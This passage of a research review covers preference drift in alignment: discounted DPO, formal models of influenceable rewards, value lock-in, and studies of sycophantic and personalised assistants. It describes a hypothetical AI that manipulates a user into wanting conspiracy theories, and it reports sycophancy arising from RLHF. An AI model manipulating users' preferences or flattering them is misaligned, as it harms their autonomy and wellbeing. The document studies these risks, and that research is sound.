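| Weighting | Weight on the last 20 weeks | Predicted share choosing practical | Practical score minus sympathetic score |
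|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks equal | 20% | 32% | −0.8 |
| γ = 0.95 | 65% | 59% | 0.4 |
| γ = 0.9 | 88% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Last 20 weeks only | 100% | 80% | 1.4 |

Discounting ranks the practical text higher but still understates how strongly people now favour it. A smaller γ gives a more accurate estimate but leaves less data to average over. At γ = 0.95, the 100 weeks together carry as much weight as 20 undiscounted weeks, and at γ = 0.9 they carry as much as 10.

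Son and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the discount:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

Here B is a limit on the total drift, d is the number of features in the model, and T is the number of time steps. More drift calls for a smaller γ. With this choice of γ, they proved that the policy's expected shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The standard bound for preferences that don't drift shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 16 times as much data with drift and four times as much without it. The rule also requires the developer to know B in advance, which is unrealistic.

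### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues had no dataset of real people's preferences changing over time, so they simulated the drift in all their experiments. In the language model experiments, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on data from 100 simulated time steps and tested whether it could predict preferences at step 101.

One test used opinion polls from different countries. The first 33 time steps had American opinions, the last 33 had German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and the steps between blended the two. The test included only questions on which the countries clearly differed. Discounted DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Including the time step in each prompt made no meaningful difference.

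In another test, one reward model labelled the pairs before a change point and a different one labelled the later ones. Discounting helped most when the change came late and affected most of the pairs, because then nearly all the training data were out of date. Ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. Discounted DPO stayed above 50%, which is a low standard because guessing would give 50%.

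The researchers also relabelled part of HH-RLHF, using a helpfulness score in the early steps and a safety score in the later ones. Across the tests with sudden changes, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. When the HH-RLHF scores changed gradually, it improved accuracy by more than 10 points. In the HH-RLHF tests, however, they set γ with a formula that included the time of the change, which a developer would not normally know. When there was no drift and discounting wasn't needed, discounted DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

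These experiments show that the method can follow the kind of change the researchers built in. They give no evidence of how fast real preferences drift, or whether they drift enough for discounting to matter. Few public datasets include the dates needed to measure this.

Dates alone would not be enough to correct for changing preferences. Anthropic's pool of annotators changed while it collected HH-RLHF, so giving older comparisons less weight would favour the later annotators even if nobody's preferences had changed. It would also discount early comparisons on subjects where nothing has changed, such as whether a response gets a date right.

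### Change after release

Discounting also cannot predict what people will want after the model is released. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will use a model aligned to past preferences.

Discounting can make the model worse if a change is temporary. If the recession ended just after release and the share of people who wanted the practical text fell back to 20%, the undiscounted model's prediction of 32% would be closer than the discounted model's 59%.

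A developer can collect new comparisons and retrain the model, or store notes about each user for a frozen model to read. *WASP* (2026) instead keeps adapting a set of weights to each user as new interactions arrive. In one of its tests, simulated film-watchers start with tastes in four genres, and some of those tastes later change. The model has to learn the new tastes without forgetting the ones that stayed the same.

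Stored notes can go out of date too. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for this with simulated six-month conversation histories in which life events change some of a user's preferences. Its wrong answers include the old preference, which helps distinguish a model that never had the information from one that had it but failed to update.

When updating a model, developers also have to decide how far users' recent choices should override earlier ones, and whether safety rules should hold even if users come to dislike them. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for training models continually, points out that forgetting an old fact is simply a loss, whereas new preferences may be meant to conflict with old ones.

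### Which self should the model serve?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. They ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instructions.

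Carroll and colleagues' formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in two ways. In the standard version, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

1. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can affect the next θ as well as the next s.
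2. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times.

An ordinary reward model is the special case in which θ never changes.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Before the change, he scores each showing at −100, and afterwards he scores it at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, these are the totals when the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step:

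| Steps | Judged by Bob as he was | Judged by Bob at each moment | Judged by Bob as he became |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment should therefore convert him if it plans for at least three steps. Most people would call that manipulation. But the same numbers could describe a woman who hates exercise until a coach persuades her to take it up, and then loves it. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a developer has to decide separately which kinds of influence are acceptable.

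Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find a serious objection to each.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for the rule | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is better informed | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation pays even sooner |
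| The person at the start | Seems to give no reason to change them | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping them become wiser than that, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they change | Rules out influence | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
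| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Prevents long-term manipulation | Makes the AI less capable, and clickbait still works at once |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Could be their calmest or best-informed self | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every possible version, each of which must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Harms none of them | Often permits only doing nothing |

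The example of Derek most clearly illustrates the objection to following a user's initial preferences. Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, so the assistant encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved.

RLHF partly resembles judging an interaction by the user's preferences after it, and partly by their preferences before it. Annotators judge a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, since a response can win by flattering or persuading the annotator before they choose. Once the reward model is frozen, it applies preferences recorded before the interaction. With a fixed preference dataset, though, those preferences usually belong to an annotator who made the choice months or years earlier, rather than to the user.

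Retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a developer asked Bob for new comparisons after he became a conspiracy theorist, he would choose responses that promoted conspiracy theories. The new data would accurately record his current preferences and train the system to continue as before.

These arguments rely on small invented examples in which the system starts with an accurate model of how people's preferences will change. They prove that each rule can go wrong, but don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

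### How an assistant could hold values back

Tomašev and colleagues study a slower kind of influence, using a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, the assistant has an estimate of them, M, and conditions in society favour some set of values, E. At each step, the estimate and the values change as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + influence of other people + random change

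The assistant updates its estimate at speed λ and pulls the user towards that estimate with strength α. The user learns from experience at speed w. When conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values eventually trail behind them by a fixed distance. We can derive this distance in two steps if we ignore other people and random change.

1. The assistant's estimate has to keep moving at speed v as well. So λ(V − M) = v, and the estimate trails the user by v/λ.
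2. The user also moves at speed v, which gives v = w(E − V) − α · v/λ. Rearranging gives E − V = (v/w) · (1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the distance would be v/w. With α = 0.1, an assistant that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) increases the distance by 20%, and one that updates slowly (λ = 0.01) makes it 11 times as large. As λ approaches zero, the distance grows without limit, an extreme case of what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in.

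In the full model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their current values. If a user and an assistant have both fallen behind, they therefore still match, and there is no sign of the problem in their conversations.

A model with fixed weights resembles an assistant with λ = 0, although stored memories can make it more responsive. It could also pull a whole population in the same direction, because every user gets the same weights. But the simulation uses no human data, and it measures success by how well people's values fit the conditions around them, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting those conditions is sometimes right. Its conclusions depend heavily on α, the strength of the assistant's pull, which only studies of real users can measure.

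### Emotional support from AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI about emotions makes people more likely to choose one later. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five minutes of messaging, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

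Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it again. Judging by their own counts, though, most of the gap between people assigned to an AI and people assigned to a person seems to have come from the human conversations. In the AI group, the share choosing an AI barely changed, from about 68% before the conversation to 70.1% after. In the human group, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Participants in the human group had found their partners much less judgemental than they expected.

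The same paper reports a longer study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. Across all groups, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

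| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is better evidence that using a model can change what people want. The study had no group without AI, but the people who discussed non-personal topics serve as a comparison, and their answers hardly changed. The statistical analysis accounted for the groups' different starting levels.

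The study found a change in whom people said they would talk to. It didn't measure which responses they would choose or whom they actually turned to. Someone could become more willing to confide in ChatGPT while still preferring the same kind of answer from it.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. All three assistants used GPT-4o, with different instructions or processing.

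People who used the neutral assistant were more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the assistant. Among people who used the sycophantic assistant, this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared early and persisted for the three weeks. The sycophantic group also reported lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they spent about as much time with others.

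Both effects are small, and they may be even smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked topics on which flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. But participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant over the three weeks even though it kept no memory between conversations, which shows that a user's view of a model can change without the model adapting to the user.

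A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring preferences between responses. Each of 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of assistant, which were unlabeled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. However, they were comparing whole conversations rather than individual responses. They also chose only once, so the result doesn't show whether weeks of flattery would make them like it more or tire of it.

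### Five days of personal advice

Personalisation might strengthen such effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had access to earlier conversations, another used a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person.

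Participants felt closer to the model with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, but these ratings rose about equally fast for all three versions. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or share intimate information with one. Since every group used a model, some of these changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Personalisation did make some difference. Participants' sharing of personal information increased faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations. At first, they were less willing to follow advice from either personalised version. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that people were put off by its instructions to personalise rather than by any knowledge it had of them.

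The study measured people's attitudes, their willingness to follow advice and how much they disclosed, but not whether they came to prefer different responses. If a developer collected comparisons on the fifth day instead of the first, the annotators would feel closer to the model and might judge its advice more generously, but the experiment did not test this.

### Measuring drift directly

Researchers could measure how people's preferences change while they use an assistant by asking them to choose between the same pairs of responses before and after months of use. Repeating comparisons, as Keswani and colleagues did, would show how much people change their answers anyway. Randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to none, would show how much of the remaining change came from the assistant.

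Such a study would be difficult to run well. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that long experiments lose participants, and that people may talk differently to a model when they know researchers will read the conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the month-long study with OpenAI, only 981 remained in the final analysis. A control group would also be harder to find now than a few years ago, because many potential participants already use an assistant every day.
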